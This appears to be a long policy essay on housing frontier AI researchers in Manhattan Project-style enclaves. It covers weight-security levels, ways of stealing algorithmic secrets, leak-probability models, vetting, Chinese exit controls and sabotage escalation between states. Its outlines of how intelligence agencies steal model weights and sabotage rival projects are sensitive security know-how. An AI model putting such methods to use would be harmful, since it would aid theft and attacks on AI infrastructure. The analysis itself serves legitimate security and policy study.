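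*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, is a detailed fictional scenario of the next few years, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises. In it, the Chinese government sets up a Centralized Development Zone in mid-2026 at Tianwan, the world's largest nuclear power plant. The zone has a huge data center and "highly secure living and office spaces" for researchers who will eventually move there, and it soon receives more than 80 percent of the country's new AI chips. It is located near a large supply of electricity, as Oak Ridge was, and would house its scientists, as Los Alamos did.

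Kokotajlo and colleagues say they were trying to predict events, not recommend them, and have since stressed that they don't know when AGI will arrive. Mid-2026 has passed without any public report of such a zone.

### Five levels of security

Much of the argument over how many people an enclave would have to hold refers to a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. Sella Nevo was its lead author. The report lists 38 ways to steal or misuse model weights and defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

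| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies |

An agency of the last kind may assign more than 1,000 people to a theft for years, according to AI Frontiers. Its hackers would probe the network while recruiters approached staff at every rank. Other specialists would tamper with hardware before it was delivered or analyze the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. If these methods failed, the agency might break in. At SL5, a company would have to isolate its weights completely from outside networks, inspect devices routinely and disable most communication in the hardware itself.

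Nevo told AI Frontiers that putting a whole company behind a fence to meet such a standard is "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". Most people at an AI company do not need to read the full weights of its best model. They can run experiments through a controlled connection that never lets them copy the file, so only the small groups with direct access would work under extreme restrictions. Nevo also does not think every national AI project would need SL5, although the article said he did until the editors corrected it two weeks later. He thinks SL5 is necessary only if it is critical to keep out a hostile state's top-priority operations.

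Nevo's argument about weights is convincing, because a terabyte-sized file is stored in a known physical location and a company can count the people who have access to it. The case for isolating everyone is stronger for algorithmic secrets, since a company could limit who knows them only by keeping most of its staff from learning how its best models work. Scientists at Los Alamos could talk freely because the army fenced in everyone, so a company that isolated far fewer people would probably have to give up some of that openness.

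Nevo gives his own plan for reaching the top security level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The government would begin with small pilot centers that ran finished models but did not train new ones. It would then build and own full-sized centers costing tens of billions of dollars, which public-private partnerships would operate, as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Only vetted people needed to operate a center could enter. He does not propose housing anyone there, so the arrangement is closer to South Africa's bomb factory outside Pretoria, whose employees went home every evening, than to a closed city. He does suggest that a few people who could undermine security on their own may one day need special protection, a milder version of Sutskever's worry.

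The proposals apply the four layers of isolation very unevenly:

| Proposal | Hiding the site | Controlling entry | Limiting speech | Limiting freedom to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's bunker | Not discussed | Optional shelter for staff | None | None |
| MAGIC | No | Background checks, biometric gates | Compartments, prison for leaks | Ban on similar work afterwards |
| Aschenbrenner's Project | No | Clearances, guarded site | Work in a SCIF, prison for leaks | "Reduced", but not defined |
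| Brundage's CERN for AI | No | Secure data centers | Some secrets divided between teams | None |
| Gladstone AI's project | Thought impossible | Remote site, private vetting | Monitored messages and devices | None |
| Fictional Chinese zone | Not discussed | Secure homes and offices | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Nevo's data centers | No | Vetted operators only | Tight access to weights | None |

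None of the proposals depends on hiding the site, which took Soviet officials so much effort. More surprisingly, only Aschenbrenner's proposal and the MAGIC proposal include any restriction on leaving, and neither describes it in much detail. Several of the writers worry most about ideas that a researcher can explain in minutes, and a vetted, closely watched employee can still resign and take those ideas to a competitor. Aschenbrenner mentions the danger that a Chinese laboratory could offer such a person $100 million. Whether researchers would accept restrictions on leaving, or move to a compound at all, is a separate problem.

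### What governments had done by December 2026

There is no public evidence that any government houses frontier AI researchers in a compound, though that does not quite rule one out. Israel, South Africa and Pakistan all kept small weapons teams hidden for years, and a few dozen AI researchers would need less equipment. But they would still need a great deal of computing power to train a leading model, and that is much harder to hide.

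China has gone furthest with exit controls. According to press reports that Harris and Harris cite, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports because their work gave them access to possible state secrets. Local governments reportedly called recruiters who tried to hire its staff and told them to stop. These measures don't require a fenced compound, and they resemble Russia's present rules for people with clearances.

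The American government has focused on securing equipment. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed a memo telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. In August the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft analysis of threats to AI data centers. A law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the draft as a response to the administration's call for standards for high-security sites.

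Controls on people are less developed. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, suggests that AI companies create their own clearance-like systems, outside the government's classified programs, and appoint officers to run them. It also cites a proposed section of the 2026 defense bill that could set rules on insider threats for companies selling AI to the Department of Defense. The agenda treats such measures as work still to do, so companies had evidently not generally adopted them.

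The most organized effort to prepare for SL5 is private. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a nonprofit group of about 50 participants, including national security officials and decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and data center operators. The group is drafting a standard and building prototypes, and one of its working groups deals with personnel. It wants American companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. It thinks that on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches that level.

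Three to six months is plausible only if most of the construction is finished beforehand. Data centers take years to plan and build, and several teams told Harris and Harris that they could not bring an existing one up to the necessary standard. Nevo is more open to converting existing sites and wants the government to study which ones it could use. Either way, an organization that wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start choosing buildings and hardware now. The army could open Los Alamos within months during the war because it started with a school and rough housing and could bring in the designers' equipment on trucks.

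A RAND paper summarized by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473* compares seven American strategies for superintelligence and also recommends spending money to keep the options open without committing to one. One strategy is a consortium that would include China and share computing power and control, much like MAGIC. In another, the United States would build enclaves for survivors if every attempt at prevention failed. These would be scattered, self-sustaining settlements designed to withstand AI attacks. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the country is mostly following another of the seven, acceleration, which he compares to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seat belts or brakes.

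Washington has also become more involved with the companies in other ways. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. It is a task force, not a research site like the one in Aschenbrenner's Project. In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, leaving the researchers where they are. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported on December 4 that neither this draft nor either of the two main rival bills had become law.

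The step most like wartime compartmentalization concerned only cryptography. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team working with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and they decided how far to follow the request. In a joint statement on December 5 they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

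## Could frontier AI researchers be recruited, moved and kept in an enclave?

The difficulty of creating an enclave depends first on how many people it has to hold. Aschenbrenner imagined a few hundred researchers, but nobody has published a count of how many people know which secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that valuable methods are also found in documents, chat messages and the heads of executives and many other staff. A company that moved only the people with important knowledge would have to identify them, then prevent everyone left behind from learning new secrets.

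Other residents would also outnumber the researchers, as they did at Los Alamos, where families and service workers pushed the population far past the planners' estimate. Many researchers today have partners with careers, who would have to find work inside the enclave or stop working.

AI agents are probably reducing the number of people a project needs. Employees of leading companies told Harris and Harris that by February 2025 AI had written as much as half of their company's code, and they expected 75 percent by the end of that year. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies. An enclave could do without many of the engineers a project would have needed in 2024, but each person who stayed would direct more of the work and might know more of the secrets. The agents' working records also contain the secret methods, but a company can keep those records on isolated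 computers, which is much easier than moving a town's worth of people.

### Servers and conversations

Model weights are a large file on servers, so a company can guard them while its staff live wherever they like. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held its weights, which makes copying them slower and easier to notice. But in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner points out that states have infiltrated an atomic weapons program even though its computers had no outside connection.

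Limits on data transfer do nothing to protect an idea that someone can explain in ten minutes. Harris and Harris give the example of DeepSeek, which combined three fairly simple techniques and, by their account, made its training more than ten times as efficient. DeepSeek published the techniques, but American companies develop similar ones and keep them secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They list 44 ways to steal such methods. The experts they consulted thought that recruiting insiders and exploiting careless staff were highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest intelligence agencies.

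Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also define five levels of protection for ideas, to match RAND's five levels for weights. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice, and the middle one adds a formal system for classifying information and a program to detect disloyal insiders. According to RAND's summary, the top two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These rules would intrude on researchers' lives far more than guarding weights would, but a company could apply them to people who live at home.

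Researchers disagree about how much there is to steal. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that the information from a job at a leading company would be worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He thinks the companies have few large algorithmic secrets, because models that anyone can download are not far behind theirs. He concedes that the developers of those models probably trained them partly on the output of stronger ones, which would make the gap in methods look smaller than it is. His estimate is also about what would help him make AI safer, and a rival trying to train a model would value different information.

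Shlegeris's best example of a real secret is o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI kept o1 to itself for ten months, and he hears that the company wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method. A company in ordinary offices evidently kept a very valuable idea from its American rivals for that long, though Chinese intelligence may have obtained it.

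### Who could be cleared

Harris and Harris quote one senior researcher at a leading American company who estimated that "well over 50%" of researchers at such companies were foreign-born, and that a fairly high portion were Chinese nationals. AI Frontiers cites a count in which nearly half of the world's top researchers came from China, based on where they took their first degrees. The count includes people who work in China, so it is weak evidence about the staff of an American company, but it does show how much of the field a strict citizenship rule would exclude.

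The standard government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers. Investigators search criminal and financial records, may interview friends and relatives, and sometimes require a polygraph test. Foreign family and travel usually mean more to check. If methods keep improving at the pace Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, by the time a researcher had waited a year for a clearance, rivals would need less than half as much computing power to get the same result.

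Foreign citizens cannot ordinarily hold an American clearance. The main exception is the Limited Access Authorization, for foreigners with rare skills, which goes no higher than Secret, one step below Top Secret. Harris and Harris want to expand this program. If the project classified its most important methods as Top Secret, the government would have to change the program's rules as well as expand it.

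Harris and Harris worry about Chinese-born researchers because intelligence officials told them that China puts pressure on researchers' relatives there. By this account, Chinese officials start by limiting a family's health care or careers and can go as far as seizing property or imprisoning people. Harris and Harris say that China also presses some American citizens of Chinese origin. Their sources are unnamed former officials, and nobody has published an estimate of how many AI researchers have faced such pressure or given in to it. Harris and Harris acknowledge that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American AI, so they propose closer vetting rather than a ban.

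The wartime American government made a similar trade. It let in Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who came from countries it was fighting, and it let in Klaus Fuchs because the British vouched for him. South Africa's bomb factory admitted only native-born citizens. That rule would have excluded all three men and, if the estimate Harris and Harris heard is right, would now exclude more than half of the researchers at the leading companies.

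*AI Security Priorities* suggests a middle way, in which investigators use parts of the clearance process, such as checks for contacts with foreign intelligence, without issuing a formal clearance. Most technology companies now check little beyond criminal records and past employment. Those checks did not stop a former Google engineer from stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China, or North Korean agents from taking remote jobs at American firms under stolen identities. In the agenda's expert rankings, better vetting came tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. The agenda warns that overly strict vetting can slow research and make an organization less attractive to the best people.

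### Who would come

Pay is the easiest obstacle to remove. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year, so the government would have to hire through a contractor. Los Alamos matched many recruits' previous salaries. Doing the same for 300 researchers at, say, $10 million each would cost $3 billion a year, which is modest compared with the tens of billions the project's data centers would cost.

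Researchers' shares in their companies would be harder to replace than their salaries. A financial adviser quoted in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) says that engineers with a lot of equity often ask her what would happen if their fortunes changed. A government that merged the companies would have to decide what those shares were worth, and many of the people it most wanted could afford to retire.

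Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would sooner join a startup than move somewhere like rural North Dakota. Harris and Harris accept that some researchers would refuse to leave San Francisco for a remote site and close surveillance. But they say many researchers see their work as a calling, and they suspect many of the best would put up with these conditions rather than "be left behind". Harris and Harris have talked to far more of these researchers than most outsiders have, but what people say about a hypothetical move is weak evidence of what they would do.

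Ball and the Harrises could both be right, because a researcher's choice would depend on the alternatives. If competing companies could still train leading models, researchers could do the same work outside an enclave. If a president claimed most of the country's computing power for one project, they would have to go abroad to do that work anywhere else. Los Alamos competed with universities and industry for recruits, but the country was at war, and the draft discouraged young men from quitting. The Soviet Union and China assigned people to their sites. An American enclave in peacetime would have none of these advantages unless most researchers came to believe that the country was in a comparable emergency.

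Some of the researchers an enclave most needed might also object to its conditions on principle, as Edward Condon did before resigning from Los Alamos. A resignation like his would matter more in a team of 300 than in a company of thousands, and the person would leave knowing the enclave's secrets.

### The arithmetic of leaks

A simple model makes it possible to see how much the size of the group matters. Suppose that each of $N$ people leaks in any given year with probability $p$, independently of everyone else. The chance that nobody leaks in $t$ years is then

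$$(1-p)^{Nt}$$

because each person has to get through every year without leaking. If $p$ is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, a group of 300 has a 91 percent chance of keeping its secret for three years, and a group of 5,000 has a 22 percent chance. If $p$ is 0.001, the chance for the group of 300 falls to 41 percent. These values of $p$ are only illustrations. But $N$ and $p$ have almost interchangeable effects, so cutting a group from 5,000 people to 300 helps about as much as making each of the 5,000 seventeen times less likely to leak.

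In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate $p$ to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could not stay hidden. He used three real secrets that came out. These were the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and an FBI scandal over bad forensic evidence. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the date it happened, and solved for $p$. Over six years in both cases, he estimated about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM, with 30,000 people, and about 2.5 in ten thousand for the FBI case, with 500 people.

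Putting his lowest and highest values into the simple formula gives these chances of three years without a leak:

| Yearly chance that one person leaks | 300 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000004 (PRISM) | 99.6% | 94% |
| 0.0001 (illustration) | 91% | 22% |
| 0.000245 (FBI) | 80% | 2.5% |
| 0.001 (illustration) | 41% | Almost none |

Grimes's estimates are too uncertain to support a choice between these rows. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are very few and that the group sizes are guesses. For PRISM, Grimes deliberately favored the conspirators by counting the agency's entire workforce, which he knew was too many. If only 300 people knew about the program, the same method would give a $p$ a hundred times higher, and the chance that an enclave of 300 keeps its secret would drop from 99.6 to 69 percent.

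Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the same complaint about group sizes and adds that Grimes sampled only secrets that had come out. Leaving out the secrets that never did makes $p$ too high, while the inflated group sizes make it too low. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so there is no way to tell which error is larger.

Robbins also found a mathematical mistake. In Grimes's graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as the conspirators died, as if people could forget it again. In *Correction* (2016), published five weeks after the original paper, Grimes fixed this and noted that his conclusions, which assumed groups of constant size, still stood. Even after the correction, his formula for a constant group has a smaller flaw:

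$$L = 1-e^{-t\,(1-(1-p)^{N})}$$

Here $L$ is the chance of exposure within $t$ years. Because $1-(1-p)^N$ cannot exceed 1, the chance of exposure in the first year cannot exceed 63 percent, however many conspirators there are. For a few hundred people, the result is almost the same as in the simple formula.

Los Alamos provides a rough check. Its population averaged roughly 4,000 over two and a half years, so the four known spies amount to a rate of about 0.0004 per person per year. The true rate among people who knew secrets must be higher, because the population included children and there may have been other spies. The estimate also rests on only four cases. But Los Alamos was a guarded town where censors read the mail, so it is hard to see why an AI enclave would do much better.

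### Why the leaks would not be independent

Both formulas assume that each person's decision to leak is independent of everyone else's. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, in which Grimes used the model again, states this openly and also assumes that past leaks don't affect the chance of later ones. These assumptions poorly describe people who live in one compound, work for the same managers and eat in the same cafeteria, because a hated rule or an unfair dismissal would make many of them more likely to talk at the same time.

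The result changes if the people in a compound share a mood. Suppose a compound is equally likely to turn out contented, with a $p$ of 0.0001, or bitter, with a $p$ of 0.0019. The average is still 0.001, as in the last row of the table, but the chance that 300 people go three years without a leak rises from 41 percent to 55 percent. It is 91 percent in the contented compound and 18 percent in the bitter one. The simple model's estimate of the danger is therefore too high for a typical compound and far too low for an unhappy one, where several people might leak and a rival could check their accounts against each other.

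Foreign intelligence agencies also look for people with debts, grievances or vulnerable relatives, so an enclave's security may depend less on how trustworthy its average resident is than on the resident who is easiest to recruit or coerce. Vetting can lower this risk, though it would have to identify the same people.

Ordinary resignations could easily matter more than spying. At a $p$ of 0.001, a group of 300 would produce about one leak every three years. If only one researcher in twenty left each year, 15 people who know the secrets would leave annually. Axios reports that researchers move often between rival AI companies, which interrupts projects and unsettles colleagues, so one in twenty may well be too low. California, where most of the leading companies are based, does not enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. Without exit control, an enclave that keeps spies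 out might still lose its methods when researchers leave for other jobs.

However, a secret AI method is easier to keep because it has to last only until competitors discover it themselves, which Shlegeris's estimate suggests often takes months. Over six months, 300 people with a $p$ of 0.001 have an 86 percent chance of keeping a secret, compared with 41 percent over three years. Compartmentalization also helps, but less than it may seem to. If 5,000 people were split into 20 groups of 250 and each group knew a different secret, any one secret would have a 93 percent chance of lasting three years at a $p$ of 0.0001. The chance that all 20 secrets lasted would still be 22 percent.

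### Secrecy inside the companies

AI companies already use some of these measures. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the number of people who could see its new algorithms. Staff working on o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared office space. The company also kept some of its technology on offline computers and controlled access to some rooms with fingerprint scanners. These rules resemble those at wartime Oak Ridge much more than those at Los Alamos.

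The restrictions appear to be loose in practice. Shlegeris estimates that a technical employee knows more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider like him does not. He says researchers sometimes tell him, unprompted, what sound like important company secrets. If one outsider hears several of these, the yearly chance that an employee leaks a secret must be far above any number in the table. Most of these leaks presumably reach friends in the same field rather than foreign agents, but those friends can repeat them.

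Companies could tighten their rules considerably before they needed to house researchers in an enclave. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with a clearance, exposed PRISM and other programs of the National Security Agency, one of the most closely guarded organizations in the world. According to AI Frontiers, the agency then began requiring two authorized people to approve sensitive actions and began monitoring staff for unusual behavior. These measures treated every employee as a possible risk but did not require the agency to house any of them.

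### Travel limits in China

China relies on exit control to keep its AI researchers. For years its travel limits applied mainly to executives of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that important AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that some companies were also asking top researchers to hand in their passports, a practice that had begun at DeepSeek.

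In September the limits began to cover some researchers' families. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, officials told founders and executives in AI and chip companies that their spouses and children needed permission even for short trips. The rule doesn't ban all travel, and it is unclear whether it covers every restricted person's family. Bloomberg's sources are unnamed, but the legal powers are public. Rules in force since September 15 let the state stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in ways that endanger industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), warns that officials can define such offenses vaguely and that outsiders will learn how far the powers reach only from actual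 cases.

The travel rules target researchers taking jobs abroad, the loss that a fence is least able to prevent. Chinese officials became more worried about this after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the deal. Also keeping their families in China gives researchers on business trips a strong reason to return. But a researcher who cannot travel can still explain an idea over the phone or to a foreign visitor in Beijing, so the rules are better at keeping skilled people in China than at protecting its algorithmic secrets.

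The American government would find this hard to copy. Employees with clearances have to report foreign travel in advance and can lose the clearance if they don't, but the government cannot normally stop a citizen who has committed no crime from leaving the country. It could write stricter terms into volunteers' contracts, but that would make volunteering less attractive.

The Chinese rules may also discourage some researchers from staying. InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that relayed the same Bloomberg report, adds that ambitious researchers may now have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Officials restrict people once their work becomes important, so a talented graduate who wants to remain free to move has a reason to leave before then.

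## Would an AI enclave do more good than harm?

A government that could recruit several hundred AI researchers and isolate them would still have to decide whether doing so was worthwhile. Supporters of an enclave mainly want to gain time. American developers who are months ahead of China's can slow down to test a model that looks dangerous, but if China has copied their work, any pause may lose them the lead. Stolen methods could save a rival years of research, according to RAND. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* include extending the American lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks".

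A lead over rivals makes people safer only if someone decides to use it to slow down. The Manhattan Project's leaders could have done this by late 1944, when they had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but they pressed on, and Joseph Rotblat left over it. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay about Leo Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg's wartime and Cold War weapons work, says that Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb program in 1942. It advises finding out whether a race exists and being careful when people emphasize secrecy. An enclave makes it harder to find out whether a race exists, because it also keeps out people who could tell its leaders that they are wrong about their rival.

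Competition can also make leaders more reckless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of an AI system. By their account, when scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Most of the enclave proposals explain in much more detail how to protect a lead than how anyone would decide to use it.

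### How much delay a lead can pay for

Isolation also uses up some of the lead it protects, because isolated people work more slowly. A rough model can show how much slowing is too much. Suppose a project is $L$ months ahead of its rival and has $T$ months of work left. Isolation lowers the probability that the rival steals the work from $q$ to $r$, but it lengthens the remaining work by a fraction $s$, or $sT$ months.

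The model assumes that a theft erases the whole lead and that the rival keeps working at the same speed either way. The project can then expect to finish with a lead of $(1-q)L$ months in ordinary offices and $(1-r)L - sT$ months in an enclave. The enclave preserves more of the lead only if

$$(q-r)L > sT$$

With a lead of 6 months and 18 months of work remaining, isolation that cuts the risk of theft from 0.8 to 0.3 saves 3 months of lead on average. It therefore protects more lead than it loses only if it lengthens the remaining work by less than 3/18, or about 17 percent. With a lead of 3 months, the limit is about 8 percent. Both leads are plausible, since in 2025 analysts at Recorded Future, a cyber-intelligence company, thought that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. The theft probabilities are only illustrations.

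Changing the other assumptions mostly makes the enclave look worse:

| Assumptions, with 18 months of work left | Delay the project can afford | Largest tolerable slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 6-month lead, theft risk falls from 80% to 30% | 3 months | 17% |
| The same, with a 3-month lead | 1.5 months | 8% |
| 6-month lead, but theft erases only half of it | 1.5 months | 8% |
| 6-month lead, but cheaper security has already cut the risk to 50% | 1.2 months | 7% |
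| 6-month lead, but the move itself costs 2 months | 1 month | 6% |

The fourth row is probably the fairest comparison. A company can guard its model weights and restrict who sees its newest methods without moving anyone, so only the risk an enclave removes beyond that should count in its favor. A theft might well erase only part of the lead, because a rival would still need enough computers to use the stolen methods. But if AI systems begin improving themselves quickly, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does now.

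Nobody has measured $s$, even for Los Alamos or Israel's bomb project, where secrecy evidently wasted some time. An AI enclave could avoid some of that delay by letting information in freely and restricting only what goes out. AI agents now do much of the routine work, and they can run inside an enclave as well as outside it. But researchers also learn by talking to people at other companies, and they would have to give up those conversations.

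There are at least some published guesses for the other half of the model, how much isolation reduces leaks. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in 2026. In its *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the group guesses that about 67 percent of new methods would reach secret projects elsewhere if developers published nearly everything. Some progress would not leak even then, because it consists of large datasets that would stay inside. The group guesses 47 percent if researchers worked inside a security boundary but could come and go, and 14 percent if they could neither leave nor send information out.

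These are fractions of methods leaked, not probabilities of theft, and the group stresses that its members are not security experts. But if losing a third of the methods shortens the lead by a third, the same formula applies. With a 6-month lead, stopping researchers from leaving would justify a further slowdown of up to 11 percent. Moving them from complete openness into a compound they could leave would justify only about 7 percent. If the guesses are roughly right, most of the benefit comes from exit control, which most enclave proposals leave out.

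### Public authority and a single site

One argument for putting the work under public authority is that so few people control it now. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of the leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Each of these executives can release a model that other people might use to harm millions. A government project would at least answer to elected officials, and Congress could investigate it.

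Gibbons's comparison also shows that public authority can leave a decision to one person. The American government has owned its nuclear weapons from the start, yet it left the decision to use them to the president alone. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with this. Gibbons considers the danger of giving one individual so much responsibility the useful part of the nuclear analogy, but she thinks nuclear analogies on the whole are misdirecting AI policy. She names the Manhattan Project comparison as one of three parts of the analogy that have had too little scrutiny.

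Analysts at CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, object that AI has no clear endpoint, unlike a bomb or a moon landing. This matters for an enclave because nobody can say what event would let AI researchers go home. Scientists put up with Los Alamos for a little over two years and left when the war ended. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* credits the army with building the secret cities where the breakthroughs could happen, though the evidence that isolation helped is much weaker.

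An enclave might also make it easier to enforce a ban on everyone else. If only one place may train the most capable models, any large training run elsewhere is a violation, and inspectors needn't argue about whether it was safe. Hausenloy and colleagues relied on this in their plan for an international consortium. But the rule applies to computers, and a government could confine advanced training to a few sites without confining the people who design it. The *AI 2040* plan does roughly this. It puts companies' research data centers on shared campuses, where American and Chinese monitors record what the computers do, but lets researchers work wherever they like.

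A purely national enclave would be hard for other countries to inspect. China would have no reason to believe American assurances about what went on inside, and the secrecy that protected the project's methods would also hide any breach of an agreement. A commenter on *AI 2040* proposed a way around this, in which cleared researchers work in secret but Chinese officials are permanently stationed in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Under such an agreement, the United States would give up the lead over China that most American supporters want an enclave to protect.

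### What outsiders catch

Secrecy at AI companies already limits outside criticism. *Total research transparency would be nice*, published in Planned Obsolescence by a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how METR prepared a report on the risk that AI companies could lose control of their models. METR had to justify in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to that risk. It could ask about dangers it had already thought of, but it could not ask open-ended questions, such as how a company trained its models. The staff member's friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

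The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what to redact. For months only a handful of people at METR could discuss all the evidence. When they could finally talk to more colleagues, considerations came up that they had missed. One employee, who was testing a company's safeguards from inside, spent three weeks hiding his progress from his manager. If companies in ordinary offices cause this much trouble for evaluators they have invited in, an enclave would very likely cause more.

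The usual reply is that cleared insiders can criticize each other. The Soviet Union set up a second weapons institute partly for this reason, and a government could run two AI enclaves and have each review the other's work. Researchers at rival companies may be the best critics, since they understand the methods and would gladly point out a competitor's recklessness. But *AI 2040* warns that rivals share an interest in weak rules for their industry. If one government ran both enclaves, their researchers would also share an employer, clearances and probably many assumptions. Having so few people check the work would matter more than it did for bombs, because a test could show whether a bomb worked, while nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe.

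### Openness between rivals

The AI Futures Project reaches the opposite conclusion to the enclave proposals. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate frontier AI together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Developers publish almost all their methods, code and experiments, while the model weights stay locked in data centers. The main purpose of this openness is better regulation, because officials who want to understand the newest models must currently rely on employees of the companies they are trying to regulate. The group also expects openness to weaken the race, because a company gains little from a risky new method if its competitors can see it at once.

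Among other alternatives, the group considers a sealed site that researchers and auditors could not leave. The group rejects the idea mainly because so little information would come out that outsiders would have to trust the auditors completely. It is more worried about poor regulation than about secret projects elsewhere.

Its critics doubt that either government would agree to publish so much. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the agreement would attract Beijing because it gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and that these same terms are the most likely to make it fail. The METR staff member, who likes the idea, concedes that it would wipe out companies' most valuable secrets and give up a large part of the American lead, and expects a more limited system of outside audits instead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually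 a Deal?* adds that the scenario has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to learn on the job, and the two governments have to argue over whether to allow it.

Commenters on the scenario raised a different problem. Nobody can take back a published method if openness turns out to be a mistake, whereas a government can always publish its secrets later. One commenter wanted criminal penalties for passing on advanced methods, to slow research and gain time. A member of the project replied that limits on speech would probably damage public judgment about AI risks, though he was open to stricter rules if someone could reduce that harm.

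Secrecy is easier to reverse than openness, but a government may make decisions in secret that it cannot reverse. If it released a dangerous model because no outsider had seen the warning signs, publishing its records later would not undo the release. Reversibility is therefore the strongest argument for keeping secret the methods that would let small groups build dangerous systems cheaply, but a weak argument for withholding test results and accident reports.

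### Sabotage and escalation

Hendrycks and colleagues think a national project meant to beat China would provoke it. They imagine the president directing AI chips to a desert compound staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites would easily spot the compound. China would see both an American monopoly on superintelligence and an American loss of control as bad outcomes, and would act to prevent them.

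*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, describes a standoff in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that fears a rival's project would start with espionage. It might then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, then to open cyberattacks on the data center or its power plant, and finally to missiles. According to the paper, burying the site would not solve the problem. An underground data center would take three to five times as long to build, could cost several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to disloyal insiders and to sabotage during construction.

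Hiding the project might itself alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn that this meant they were working on a bomb. A rival today would also track the movements of well-known researchers, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*.

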